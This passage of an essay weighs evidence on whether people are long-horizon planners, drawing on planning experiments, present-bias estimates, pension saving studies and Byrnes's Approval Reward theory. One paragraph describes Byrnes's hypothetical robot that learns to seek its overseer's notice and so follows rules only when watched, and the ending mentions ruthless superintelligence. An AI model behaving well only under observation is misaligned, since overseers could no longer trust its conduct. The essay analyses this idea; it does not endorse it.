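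Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and planning one step ahead and then using stored values best explained the first choice. The hurried group relied more on stored values. However, the groups were small, and the hurried group completed 500 trials while the other completed 350, so extra practice may have contributed to the difference. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task, as Feher da Silva and Hare found with the two-stage version.

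### When another step is worth it

These shortcuts look like failures of reasoning, but planning takes time and effort that people could use for something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call behaviour resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited mental resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) describes the ideal on this view as the best strategy that a particular brain can carry out in a particular environment, after subtracting the cost of using it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) expresses the value of a planning strategy as:

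Value = expected reward − λN

Here N is the number of planning operations and λ is the penalty for each one. A good planner continues only while the next operation is likely to improve the decision by more than λ.

For example, a commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes. Another route has a one in four chance of taking 22 minutes and will otherwise take 38. Its average is 34 minutes, so without further thought she would take the usual one. If she works out the other route in detail, she will learn which of the two times is right, and will switch only if it is 22 minutes. The expected saving is:

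0.25 × (30 − 22) + 0.75 × 0 = 2 minutes

Suppose a commuter expects to save two minutes by working out a faster route. This is worth doing if it takes one minute, but if it takes three, she should leave by her usual route. If she will make the same journey 200 times, however, the expected saving is 400 minutes, and three minutes of planning are clearly worthwhile. She should then remember the answer and reuse it as long as the roads don't change, so from the second morning onwards she will appear to be travelling out of habit.

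An agent that cares only about outcomes, but has limited time and computing power, may plan a few steps, rely on stored values and repeat what worked before. So seeing people do these things doesn't refute the view that they seek outcomes. Even very shallow planning can be useful for the little computation it takes. The one-step program in Collins's study examined about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper program, yet its estimates of who would win were strongly related to the results of perfect play.

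Shallow planning doesn't support the resource-rational account either, because an agent with a fixed limit of three steps would also plan shallowly. The account can also fit almost any single estimate of depth, since a large enough λ (the weight on planning effort) makes even very little planning look rational. A better test is whether people plan more when planning takes less effort or becomes more useful.

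### Does depth rise with time and stakes?

People plan further ahead when they have more time. In another experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth rose by about 0.6 of a move between the 5-second and 20-second limits. People didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time.

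Planning further ahead when given more time is weak evidence that people sensibly weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes. A program that searched until a timer stopped it would also go deeper with more time, without making any such comparison. An outcome-seeking planner should use extra time mainly where it can improve the decision.

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues analysed about 25,000 moves that players on the chess website Lichess made from two common positions. To estimate the value of thinking in each position, they compared the moves a chess engine chose after looking one step and fifteen steps ahead. In one position the two moves were the same, so further thought had no value. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage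 points.

Players with more time on the clock thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger where thinking could help. Extra time led to better moves there and made no difference to move quality in the other position. Two positions are limited evidence for a general claim, but Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, also found that players' thinking time follows the value of further thought. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, found a similar pattern in reaction times in two laboratory experiments. Thinking time is only an indirect measure of depth, because a player can spend a minute comparing many first moves without following any of them far. Across millions of Lichess moves, players also adjust their attention less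 than an agent that allocated it perfectly would.

The evidence on stakes is more mixed. Eluchans and colleagues doubled the points for half of their puzzles, and people's planning depth followed the same pattern in both halves. This fits the resource-rational account if people were already planning as far as each puzzle required, but the extra points may also have been too small to matter. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) found that larger rewards made people plan more, but only when planning was likely to earn more than relying on stored values.

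People can also consider distant consequences first. When experimenters hide the payoffs along several routes and make participants wait three seconds to uncover each one, participants most often start at the far end if the largest gains and losses are there. By then they have usually had plenty of practice and immediate feedback, which people choosing a pension or a career do not get.

Huys's results are the clearest evidence that people don't plan in a fully sensible way, because people pruned after large losses just as much when doing so lost them points. Pruning may work well in ordinary life, and people may have brought the habit into the laboratory, but they would still be following a fixed rule without checking whether it helps in the case at hand. Overall, people adjust their planning in roughly the direction that an outcome-seeking agent would, but incompletely, and some of their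 shortcuts don't respond to consequences.

### Years in a single step

All of these tasks last minutes, and the experimenter decides what counts as winning. They measure how well people pursue a goal they have been given, but not whether they have goals for the distant future. In most of them, the rules are also fixed and people can see everything relevant. In a press release on Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, one of van Opheusden's co-authors, called it "crucial that we connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life".

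A large obstacle to measuring how many steps ahead people plan is that a step in a life plan can be much bigger than a move in a game. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) explains how people split a task into simpler subtasks and plan each one separately. A teenager might plan to train as a doctor, specialise in surgery and then move home to work near her parents. This plan has only three steps but covers about fifteen years, and she can leave details such as which lectures to attend until later.

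Large steps also make long plans possible. Someone with ten options each day who planned ten years day by day would face about 10^3,650 possible sequences. If she considers five options at each of four stages, there are only 5^4 = 625, and she can discard most of those immediately. A person who plans only four steps ahead may therefore be planning thirty seconds or thirty years ahead, and none of these experiments measures how much time the steps cover.

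## Checking choices whose payoff is years away

Someone who puts money into a pension at 30 may not spend it until she is 75. Economists have records of such decisions for millions of people, and a precise model of what a good planner would do.

### The life-cycle model

In the life-cycle model, a person treats all her saving and spending as parts of one plan. She chooses how much to spend each year so as to get the most enjoyment over her whole life, given what she expects to earn and how long she may live. In symbols, she maximises:

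E[u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

Here c is her spending in each year and u is the enjoyment, or utility, that it brings. The discount factor, δ, is usually a little below 1 and gives later years less weight. E means that she averages over possible futures, such as losing her job or living to 100. Whatever she doesn't spend earns interest at a rate r, so her wealth, a, changes with her income, y:

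a₁ = (1 + r)(a₀ + y₀ − c₀)

An extra $1,000 adds more enjoyment in a poor year than in a rich one, so the best plan usually spreads spending fairly evenly. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years in retirement. Ignoring interest and discounting, she can spend $26,667 a year for life if she saves a third of her pay. If the state pays her a $16,000 yearly pension in retirement, she can spend $32,000 a year and needs to save only a fifth (ignoring the taxes that fund the pension). Someone with small savings may therefore have planned well.

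### Discounting and changing one's mind

The model above uses exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of anything t years away by δ^t. Each extra year of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way may be very impatient, but she won't change her mind merely because time has passed.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second number, β, which reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. The weights on this year and the following years are then:

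1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

If β is 1, this is exponential discounting again, and if it is below 1, the person has present bias. The table shows how three people would value two pairs of offers, assuming they value money in proportion to its amount.

| Person | $500 now | $550 in one year | $500 in one year | $550 in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 0.97) | $500 | $534 | $485 | $517 |
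| Impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.90) | $500 | $495 | $450 | $446 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.8, δ = 0.97) | $500 | $427 | $388 | $414 |

The patient person waits for the $550 in both cases, and the impatient person takes the $500 in both. The present-biased person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but plans to wait when both payments are at least a year away. Once that year has passed, she faces the first choice and takes the $500 after all.

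A low δ makes a person less of a long-horizon optimiser by shortening her horizon, and a low β does so by making her choices less consistent over time. A present-biased person who expects to change her mind may lock her money away, much as people in the phone experiment set limits on their apps.

### How impatient are people?

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between money now and more money later. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between sums adjusted to local incomes. If someone took the money now, the researchers raised the later amount to $600 and then to $750. They also asked about making payments, larger sums and longer delays to check whether people's answers were consistent.

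The researchers scored each person from 0, for always choosing the patient option, to 19, for never choosing it. The overall average was 10.3, with country averages from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was within countries. About 54% of participants showed at least one of the inconsistencies the researchers looked for. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more steeply than losses. Present bias was less common, so most participants did not show it.

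The choices were hypothetical, and a high score doesn't always mean poor planning. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 next year will buy what $367 buys today, so a careful planner should take $500 now. People in countries with very high inflation chose immediate gains more often, and Ruggeri and colleagues call such choices rational in those circumstances.

Other experiments estimate β directly. In the convex time budget method, which Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, people divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and money they leave until later earns interest. By varying the interest rate and the dates, researchers can separate impatience from the fact that each extra dollar brings less enjoyment, which can look like impatience in simpler methods. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation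 using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a lot.

Household finances suggest much stronger present bias. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, studied American households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. About 64% of those in their twenties carried high-interest card debt from month to month, as did 50% of those in their fifties. Yet the households in their fifties with card debt had an average net wealth of 4.6 times the average income for their age, mostly in forms that are hard to spend, such as a house.

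The researchers built a life-cycle model of such households, with uncertain incomes, credit cards and assets that are hard to sell. The simulated households' debts and wealth at each age were closest to the real ones when β was 0.53 and δ was 0.99. When the researchers fixed β at 1, the best δ was 0.96, but that model could not match both the debt and the wealth.

| Weight on enjoyment that is | One year away | Ten years away | Thirty years away |
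|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit (δ = 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Present-biased fit (β = 0.53, δ = 0.99) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The present-biased household gives next year only about half the weight of this year, but it gives the distant future more weight than the exponential household does. It can therefore be strongly present-biased and still care a lot about old age. It will readily put a windfall into its house or pension, because it values money in thirty years almost as much as money in ten, but it has more trouble saving when that means spending less this month.

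### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the estimates in this table come from Laibson and colleagues' comparison of their own result with other studies. A lower β means stronger present bias.

| Evidence | People | β |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between sums of money | College students | 0.97 |
| Choices about when to do a task | The same students | 0.89 |
| Choices about tasks, in two other experiments | College students | 0.82 and 0.83 |
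| When people file their taxes | Low-income households | 0.86 |
| Payday loans, in two studies | Borrowers | 0.50 and 0.74–0.83 |
| How long people stay unemployed | Low-income and high-income workers | 0.40 and 0.89 |
| Debts and wealth | Households without a college degree | 0.53 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what people are choosing. Someone who receives $500 today need not spend it today, so her choice may depend more on her bank balance than on how much she wants to enjoy herself now. Boring work is different, because she experiences it when she does it. Imai and colleagues found that whether the reward was money explained more of the variation between studies than anything else did. The difference between money and other rewards weakened when they corrected for selective reporting, since researchers seem somewhat more likely to report results that show present bias.

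The experiments may also miss present bias because their earliest payment comes too late. *How Soon is Now?* points out that many researchers delayed this payment slightly so that it would be no easier to collect than the later one. If present bias applies only to money received immediately, even a short delay could hide it. The pooled estimates support this worry, because the length of the delay affected how much present bias studies of money found.

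The people studied also differ. A student with a spare evening is under less pressure than a parent whose car has broken down. Field studies tend to find lower β, meaning stronger present bias, among people with low incomes, perhaps partly because present bias is hard to distinguish from having no other way to pay.

The estimate of 0.53 also depends on the interest rate assumed for card debt. Laibson and colleagues set the cost of that debt at 11% a year after inflation and the return on assets such as housing at 5%. When they lowered the cost of debt to 6%, the estimate of β rose close to 1. Borrowing at 6% while earning 5% costs very little, so the model can explain the borrowing without present bias. There is good evidence that people have some present bias, but no single value of β describes people in general.

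### Automatic enrolment

Present bias predicts that people will put off joining a pension scheme, because the paperwork comes now and the benefit decades later. Many American employers offer a 401(k) retirement account, and some now enrol new workers automatically unless they opt out. A life-cycle planner would save nearly the same amount whether or not enrolment was automatic, because filling in a form takes little effort relative to the retirement savings at stake.

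*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that significantly more workers joined their company's retirement savings plan when enrolment was automatic. Many also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few workers had chosen that combination before it became the default. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to workers treating the default as advice. A worker who assumes that the company has chosen a sensible rate has some reason to keep it, so the result doesn't show that all these workers were neglecting their future.

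A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that retirement plan participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month to about 80% after 20 months.

This catching up is one reason the long-run effect is smaller than economists first thought. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Based on workers' first year, the policies seemed to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% once the researchers accounted for what happened later.

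Workers who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Many workers left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Automatic contribution increases had little effect because most workers refused them. In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase.

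The nine firms are a small sample, and the 0.6% figure is based on the assumption that people behave the same way in every later job. The evidence for long-term reasoning is also mixed. Workers who catch up within a few years are responding to their future, if slowly. Those who cash out a pension in their thirties may be giving up a lot of income in old age, though some of them will have just lost a job and needed the money.

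Even the slow start may be partly sensible. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Choukhmane in which changing one's contributions is as unwelcome as losing $250, and workers who leave early lose their employer's contributions. A new recruit then gains little by joining at once, so it makes sense for her to join later, or to stay in if her employer has already enrolled her. The model reproduces much of the observed inertia without assuming present bias.

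### Danish savers and a cut in subsidies

A larger test comes from Denmark, where the government changed retirement savings rules and tax records show how everyone responded. *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) used 41 million observations of people's savings from 1995 to 2009.

In 1999 the government cut the subsidy for one type of pension by 14 øre per krone (there are 100 øre in a krone) for people in the top tax bracket. Someone weighing costs and benefits should have changed her contributions at least a little. Of the people in that bracket who had been contributing, 81% changed nothing. Most of the other 19% stopped contributing to that type of pension.

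The people who responded seem to have been good planners. For each krone they stopped putting into the old pension, they put 57 øre into another type of pension whose subsidy had not changed, and nearly all of the rest into ordinary savings. Their total saving hardly changed, as one would expect of people who had already decided how much to save and were looking for the best place to put it. They tended to be older and wealthier, and more of them had studied economics.

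Chetty and colleagues also followed people who moved to a firm that paid more into their pension. Total saving rose by about 80 øre for each extra krone from the employer, and the effect lasted for at least ten years. A planner who was already saving the right amount would have cut her own contributions to compensate. The effect was equally large among people who had changed firms because of mass layoffs, so keen savers seeking out generous employers can't explain it. The researchers conclude that about 85% of people save passively.

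This resembles the devaluation tests, but with a payoff decades away. A subsidy cut makes an act less effective at producing its outcome, yet most people carried on as before. The comparison isn't exact, because saving in the old pension was still worth something. Someone who had thought hard about their pension in 1990 might also decide that 14 øre per krone was not worth another evening of paperwork. That explanation is less plausible for people who ignored a change in their employer's contributions for ten years.

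### Most older households had saved enough

Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, found that few households reach retirement with too little saved, whereas one would expect many to if most people save passively. They studied 6,322 American households from a survey of people aged 51 to 61 in 1992. For each, they calculated how much wealth a life-cycle planner would have built up by then, using 41 years of that household's own earnings. Their model included taxes, medical bills, children, state benefits and the risk of losing income.

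By this standard, 84.4% of households had saved enough. Among those that fell short, the median gap was only $5,260. Married couples were much less likely to fall short than single people.

The model also predicted which households would have more wealth, accounting for 86% of the variation between them. A rule of thumb that everyone saves the same share of income accounted for 15.5%, even with the best-fitting share. The 86% overstates the model's accuracy, because the model gave each household its own expected level of earnings. With far fewer such adjustments, it still accounted for 45%. This is considerable evidence that households' savings reflected their particular circumstances, as long-term planning would require.

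The share of households that had saved enough depends on some assumptions. If households could expect to earn 7% on their savings instead of 4%, a planner would have saved more, and 36% of households would have saved too little. The researchers also assumed that people could spend the full value of their homes. When they counted only half of it, 39% had saved too little.

Many households had also saved far more than their targets in the model, which is a mistake too if they would have enjoyed the money more when they were younger. Some may have wanted to leave it to their children, since people who expected to leave large bequests tended to exceed their targets by more. Scholz and colleagues admit they can't distinguish such motives from poor planning.

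### Good planning or good institutions?

A household can reach its target without planning if other people have arranged its affairs well. A couple might buy a house because they want a garden, and pay the mortgage each month because the bank requires it. The husband's employer runs a pension, and the government collects payroll taxes for Social Security, the American state pension. At 60 they own a house and have two pensions coming, although they have never worked out what they will need.

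Social Security covers much of what poorer people need for retirement. Among the 30% of households with the lowest lifetime earnings in Scholz and colleagues' sample, it was worth more than private pensions and all other wealth combined. A low earner's target for private saving can therefore be so small that she meets it while spending nearly everything she earns.

The researchers also calculated that 37% of households would have saved too little if Social Security had paid 25% less. A planner who learned of such a cut early enough would save more to make up for it. The Danish results suggest that most people would adjust little, at least when the change doesn't force them to act.

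Institutions alone still can't easily explain the life-cycle model's success. Pensions and mortgages would have to produce the right amount of wealth for households with very different earnings, and simple saving rules did badly at this. But wealth is so unequal that a measure of fit in dollars probably depends heavily on the richest households. These households have the most to plan and can pay advisers. The two sets of findings are compatible if a minority of people manage their savings actively and most of the rest make a few large decisions, such as buying a house, and leave the details to institutions.

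Asking people about their plans doesn't establish whether long-term reasoning drives their choices. The Survey of Consumer Finances, which supplied the household data for Laibson's estimates, asks which period matters most to people when they plan their saving and spending, with options from the next few months to more than ten years. A teacher whose employer provides a generous pension could sensibly choose "the next year". Someone else may choose "more than ten years" and have no savings.

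### Staying on at school

Education also means giving something up for years to gain something later. Suppose another year of study costs a student $20,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises her pay by $2,000 a year for 40 years. The extra pay is worth about $38,600 to her today with the exponential discount factor of 0.96, and about $34,700 with the present-biased values of 0.53 and 0.99. She should stay on in either case, so high enrolment can't show that students lack present bias. The bias would more likely show in whether she writes her essay tonight or leaves it until the weekend.

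High enrolment doesn't show that students are thinking about later pay. Even among those old enough to leave, some stay in school because their friends do or their parents insist.

A better test is to change what students believe about the payoff and leave the school as it is. Robert Jensen did this in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010). Boys in their eighth year of school in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much finishing secondary school would raise their earnings. Jensen gave the true figures to boys at randomly chosen schools. Over the next four years, they completed between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of school on average than boys at the other schools. Their lessons and friends had not changed, so at least some of them stayed in school to earn more later. The effect was modest, however, and the boys would have completed most of their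 schooling without the information.

### From intention to action

Present bias can also keep people from doing what they intend to do. Suppose a run takes a man 10 units of effort and brings him health benefits worth 15 units in later years. With a β of 0.53, those benefits count for only about 8 units today, so he stays at home. If he thinks about running next Monday, β also reduces the effort, to about 5 units, and he sincerely plans to go. When Monday comes, the effort counts in full again, so he stays at home.

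In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel used records from an online financial service to show that many of its American users planned to pay off their credit cards and then failed to keep to the plan. They argue that present bias explains this best, and they measure a person's short-run impatience by how much her spending jumps when she is paid.

People who form strong intentions tend to act on them, but they may also differ from other people in ways that affect their behaviour. To test the effect of intentions, researchers need to change them and see whether behaviour follows. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments of this kind in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). On average, the experiments strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger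 intention than about 75% of untreated people, but did more of the behaviour than only about 64%.

Intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it or could easily have formed a habit of it. Someone who resolves to eat better for her heart is therefore more likely to change what she orders at an unfamiliar restaurant than what she eats for breakfast.

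## Tracing routines back to plans and to social approval

Some routines began as plans, and that breakfast may be one of them. If she switched to porridge for her heart ten years ago, she is still carrying out a long-term plan when she eats it without thinking. Byrnes explains long-term behaviour differently, arguing that people keep to their plans because doing so brings an immediate social reward. The two explanations only partly conflict, because a plan can explain which routine a person has and a reward can explain why she keeps it up.

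### Plans as commitments

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes how an agent that can't calculate everything could still act sensibly. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change before it ends. Their solution is to let earlier plans limit later deliberation. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer weighs whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores clashing invitations and arranges the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

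A plan saves a person effort only if she doesn't keep reconsidering it. It can also be incomplete. She can decide to pick up a book on the way home and choose the route and credit card later. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman adds that such plans help people organise their lives over time and with each other.

When a new option clashes with a plan, this agent normally drops it without further thought. Only certain problems and opportunities make her reconsider. If too many do, the plan saves her little effort, and if too few do, she misses changes that matter. Even with a sensible balance, she will sometimes ignore an option she would have preferred if she had thought about it. So the Danish savers who ignored a subsidy cut may still have had a long-term aim, although ignoring an employer's contributions for ten years looks like too little reconsideration.

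Like a goal, a plan allows substitutes, so someone who plans to stay fit will look for another way to exercise if the local pool closes. But Bratman and colleagues were designing a rational agent, so their account doesn't show how often people's routines come from plans.

### Self-control through good habits

*More Than Resisting Temptation* (Galla and Duckworth, 2015) found that good habits may matter more than the effort of resisting impulses, which is how most psychologists have defined self-control. In one of its six studies, teenagers who had better self-control before a five-day meditation retreat had stronger meditation habits three months after it, and these habits helped explain their greater success in meeting their practice goals. Another found that students' study habits helped explain the link between self-control and their homework, grades and persistence through the first year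 of college.

Adriaanse, Kroese and colleagues had found the same pattern for unhealthy snacks in *Effortless Inhibition* (2014), and Gillebaart and Adriaanse found it for exercise among gym-goers in *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit* (2017). Galla and Duckworth suggest that people with good self-control arrange their surroundings to make the behaviour they want easy to repeat. For example, a student who leaves her phone in another room every evening needs little willpower to ignore it.

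However, self-control is linked to behaviour through intentions as well as habits. Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?*, asked more than 600 adults about eight behaviours, such as flossing and eating vegetables, and three months later asked what they had done. People with more self-control had better habits, but they also had stronger intentions and were more likely to act on them. Habits predicted behaviour less strongly in these people than in others, so they seem to be less bound by their habits.

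These studies also measure habit crudely. Conner and colleagues multiplied how often a person did something by how stable the setting was, and the product correlated at 0.84 with frequency alone. Their finding is therefore partly that frequent exercisers kept exercising. Nobody assigned self-control or habits at random, and a teenager from an orderly home may have both without having planned either.

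### One hour and 67,000 hours

Where a routine does come from a plan, the planning can take very little time compared with what follows. Suppose the nurse in the earlier example spent one hour, at eighteen, choosing a nursing degree over a history degree. She then studied for 30 hours a week, 35 weeks a year, for three years, and worked 1,600 hours a year for 40 years:

3 × 35 × 30 + 40 × 1,600 = 67,150 hours

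The hour she spent choosing is about 0.0015% of that time, but her long-term reasoning in that hour may have determined what she did all day for more than forty years.

Only some of the 67,150 hours should be credited to the hour she spent thinking, though. If she had a 90% chance of picking nursing anyway, that hour changed how she spent 10% of them on average, or about 6,700. If she left nursing after five years, the figure would be about 1,100. She also partly remade the decision whenever she considered leaving and stayed.

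She may not have reasoned about the long term even in that hour, since a decision can have long-term effects that were not the reason for it. If she chose nursing because her best friend had, a wish for company that autumn would have led to the same career.

### Routines that nobody chose for their results

Many routines don't start with a decision by the person who follows them. A hospital sets a nurse's shift hours, and she brushes her teeth before bed because her parents made her do it as a child. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked like reward and punishment since early in human history, and that people pass on regular ways of behaving as a result. According to Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, evidence suggests that people pick up, follow and enforce the rules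 around them largely automatically.

Such routines can have good long-term results that nobody in the family considered. A family may take their shoes off at the door because the grandparents did, and so keep lead dust away from a crawling baby. The benefit alone is therefore no evidence that anyone planned it. In other cases, someone other than the person acting planned the routine. A hospital's managers may have introduced handwashing to prevent infections, while a new nurse does it because everyone else does.

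None of the diary studies described earlier recorded how each routine began, so the share that started as personal plans is unknown. Employers may be responsible for many of these routines, since in one of the studies habits made up a larger share of behaviour among people who worked outside the home.

### Approval as an immediate reward

Someone who chose a routine for a distant goal still needs an immediate reason to follow it each day. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), Byrnes argues that this reason is usually social. He thinks the brain has innate rewards that make pain feel bad and food feel good when we're hungry, including one he calls Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. I feel good if Zoe seems pleased with me and bad if she seems displeased. The reward then spreads to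 similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think.

Approval Reward produces more than a desire for praise. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following rules. He expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, which would give it no reason to follow the rules when she isn't watching. Approval Reward, by contrast, depends partly on what a person is thinking, so people can take pride in following a rule when they are alone. A commenter compared this to Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it.

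Byrnes's main example is an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and takes a chemistry class now. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, an agent learns the value of an act from the rewards that follow it. For a reward 15 years away to keep even half its value, the discount factor would have to be about 0.9999 per day. His more basic objection is that no discount factor could explain the student's choice, because she has never been a doctor and so can't have learned from that reward. Something must make the class attractive today, and he claims it is almost always Approval Reward.

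He says the same of the person saving for a car, whose pride in the plan he thinks already outweighs the unpleasantness of saving.

The discount factor argument rules out one kind of learning, but not planning. The student can predict that doctors earn well and help people, and a model-based agent can value an outcome it has never experienced. Byrnes accepts that people act this way. In a comment, he proposes that someone who wants to do something either keeps getting a reward within about a second of doing it or is consciously aiming at some further result. So the student could take chemistry purely as a means, as long as she had medicine in mind.

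She probably won't think about it very often. In the text-message study, only about 4% of thoughts concerned something more than a year away. Explicit long-term aims could hardly motivate every hour of 15 years of training, so much of it must depend on habit, immediate rewards and nearer aims such as Friday's test. This is evidence for Byrnes's view that long plans need support in the present, but that support need not come from approval.

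An immediate reward can also work together with a distant one. The present-biased man in the last section stayed at home because a run took 10 units of effort and its later health benefits were worth only about 8 units to him today. If he also felt 3 units of pride as he set out, he would go, though neither the pride nor the health benefit would be enough alone. Byrnes's account of the saver makes a stronger claim, since it implies that the saver's pride would be enough without the car.

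### Why unusual plans look suspicious

If approval normally supports the first step of a long plan, a plan whose first step lacks approval should seem strange. Byrnes says that people then assume there must be some hidden approval, or that the planner is a schemer. His example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He says most people assume that the stated motive is a lie and that the person wants the money and status. He thinks earning to give has become more common because a community now admires it. He also notes that in fiction mostly villains make clever, unconventional plans, while heroes help whoever is in front of them.

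However, suspicion of earning to give has a simpler explanation. Many people want high salaries for themselves, and some of them would like to sound generous, so a listener has good reason to doubt the stated motive. It would be stronger evidence if people were equally suspicious of an odd plan with no obvious selfish benefit, such as living in a van for ten years to fund a hospital, but Byrnes doesn't offer evidence of this kind.

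### How much of this has evidence behind it?

The idea that approval is rewarding has the most support. *Defining Social Reward* reviews research on social rewards in both people and animals. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) presents evidence that pride evolved because it led people to do things that made others value them more. Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward", according to the World Economic Forum's *How pride actually benefits the greater good* (2018). Foragers depended on their band to get them through bad times, so they had to weigh their own interests against what others would think of them.

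On this view, which is close to Byrnes's, pride is useful at the moment of choice. A person with too little pride might give up something that others would have valued highly. But it doesn't follow that pride sustains most long-term plans. Byrnes bases that claim, and his guess that Approval Reward probably operates thousands of times a day, on his own observations of people.

The proposed biology is also unconfirmed. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which Byrnes presents as a hypothesis, divides the brain into parts that learn during life and parts, such as the hypothalamus, that contain innate drives. *Social drives 1* (2025) traces Approval Reward to the same circuit as three other social rewards, including one for sympathy and one for pleasure at an enemy's suffering. The circuit needs a way to mark other people as friends or enemies. Byrnes suggests that two groups of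 neurons do this by inhibiting each other, much as cells for hunger and fullness do. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found these groups.

Readers raised other objections. One thought that a concept that explains saving for a car could explain almost anything, and couldn't see what new predictions it made. Another said that making progress towards a goal feels good in itself, and cited their own ageing parents, who had started exercising only partly for their child's approval. Byrnes agrees that other drives can support planning, and gives the example of a hungry person who goes out to buy food despite feeling embarrassed about it. He therefore disagrees with these readers about how often approval is the main support.

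A third reader suggested that people learn to seek approval because it is a good rule of thumb in an unpredictable world. On this view, someone who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again is following a habit that usually serves her well. Byrnes replies that people drop learned rules when they stop being useful, as he does when he goes out in the snow without boots, but go on caring what others think even when it makes no difference to them. He concludes that this concern is innate. But the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn also kept up a learned behaviour after it stopped being rewarding. His other points, that the concern for approval appears early in life and that people can't easily switch it off, are better reasons to think it is innate.

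Another objection is that approval can't explain how people began to punish rule-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval from honest people only if they already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes answers that people first get angry for non-social reasons, as when two sisters want different takeaways and their parents will buy only one. Everyone then learns what anger signals, and some people use anger to impress others. He admits that he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

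The main claim is hard to test because Byrnes counts imagined approval as well as real approval. Suppose a woman secretly saves for a year to leave a husband whom her whole family admires. She seems to be acting without approval, but one could always say she imagines a friend cheering her on. The theory that goals drive every habit has the same weakness.

One test would be to remove the distant benefit and see whether pride alone keeps people going. The nearest evidence is Jensen's experiment in the Dominican Republic, where boys stayed at school longer after he told them how much this would raise their earnings. He gave them figures, not praise, so the distant benefit made some difference. Approval may also have helped get them to class each morning, and their parents may have become prouder of them for staying on.

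### Limited planning or social restraint?

People might fail to be ruthless optimisers because they plan too little or because social motives restrain them, and each explanation covers cases the other doesn't. Limited planning can explain why few people spend decades gathering power, but not why someone who finds a full wallet in an empty corridor hands it in, since keeping the money takes no planning. Social motives can explain why the wallet is handed in, but not why people fail to save for old age, since saving is a socially acceptable aim.

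Byrnes uses both explanations. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he credits evolution with making people less ruthless by giving them social instincts. He rejects the view that people avoid ruthlessness merely because they aren't clever or reflective enough. He also says that people built science, industry and everything else in the modern economy through consequentialist planning, with the same brain design they had in the Pleistocene. He thinks Approval Reward mainly affects what people want, rather than how well they can get it.

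In his account, the reward evolved partly because people's planning is limited. A perfect planner would seek approval whenever it was useful and ignore it otherwise. Real people, especially when young, often fail to think of this strategy or can't be bothered with it. They do better if they simply want approval, even though they then sometimes seek it when it is useless.

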